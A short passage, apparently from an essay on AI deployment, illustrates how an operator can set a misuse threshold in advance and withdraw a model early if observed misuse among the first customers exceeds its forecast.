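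The most useful predictions are therefore about the decision itself. Suppose the AGI expects at most two cases of misuse among the first hundred customers, and the operator decides beforehand to withdraw the model if there are more than five. If nine occur, she can withdraw it before anyone else gets it.
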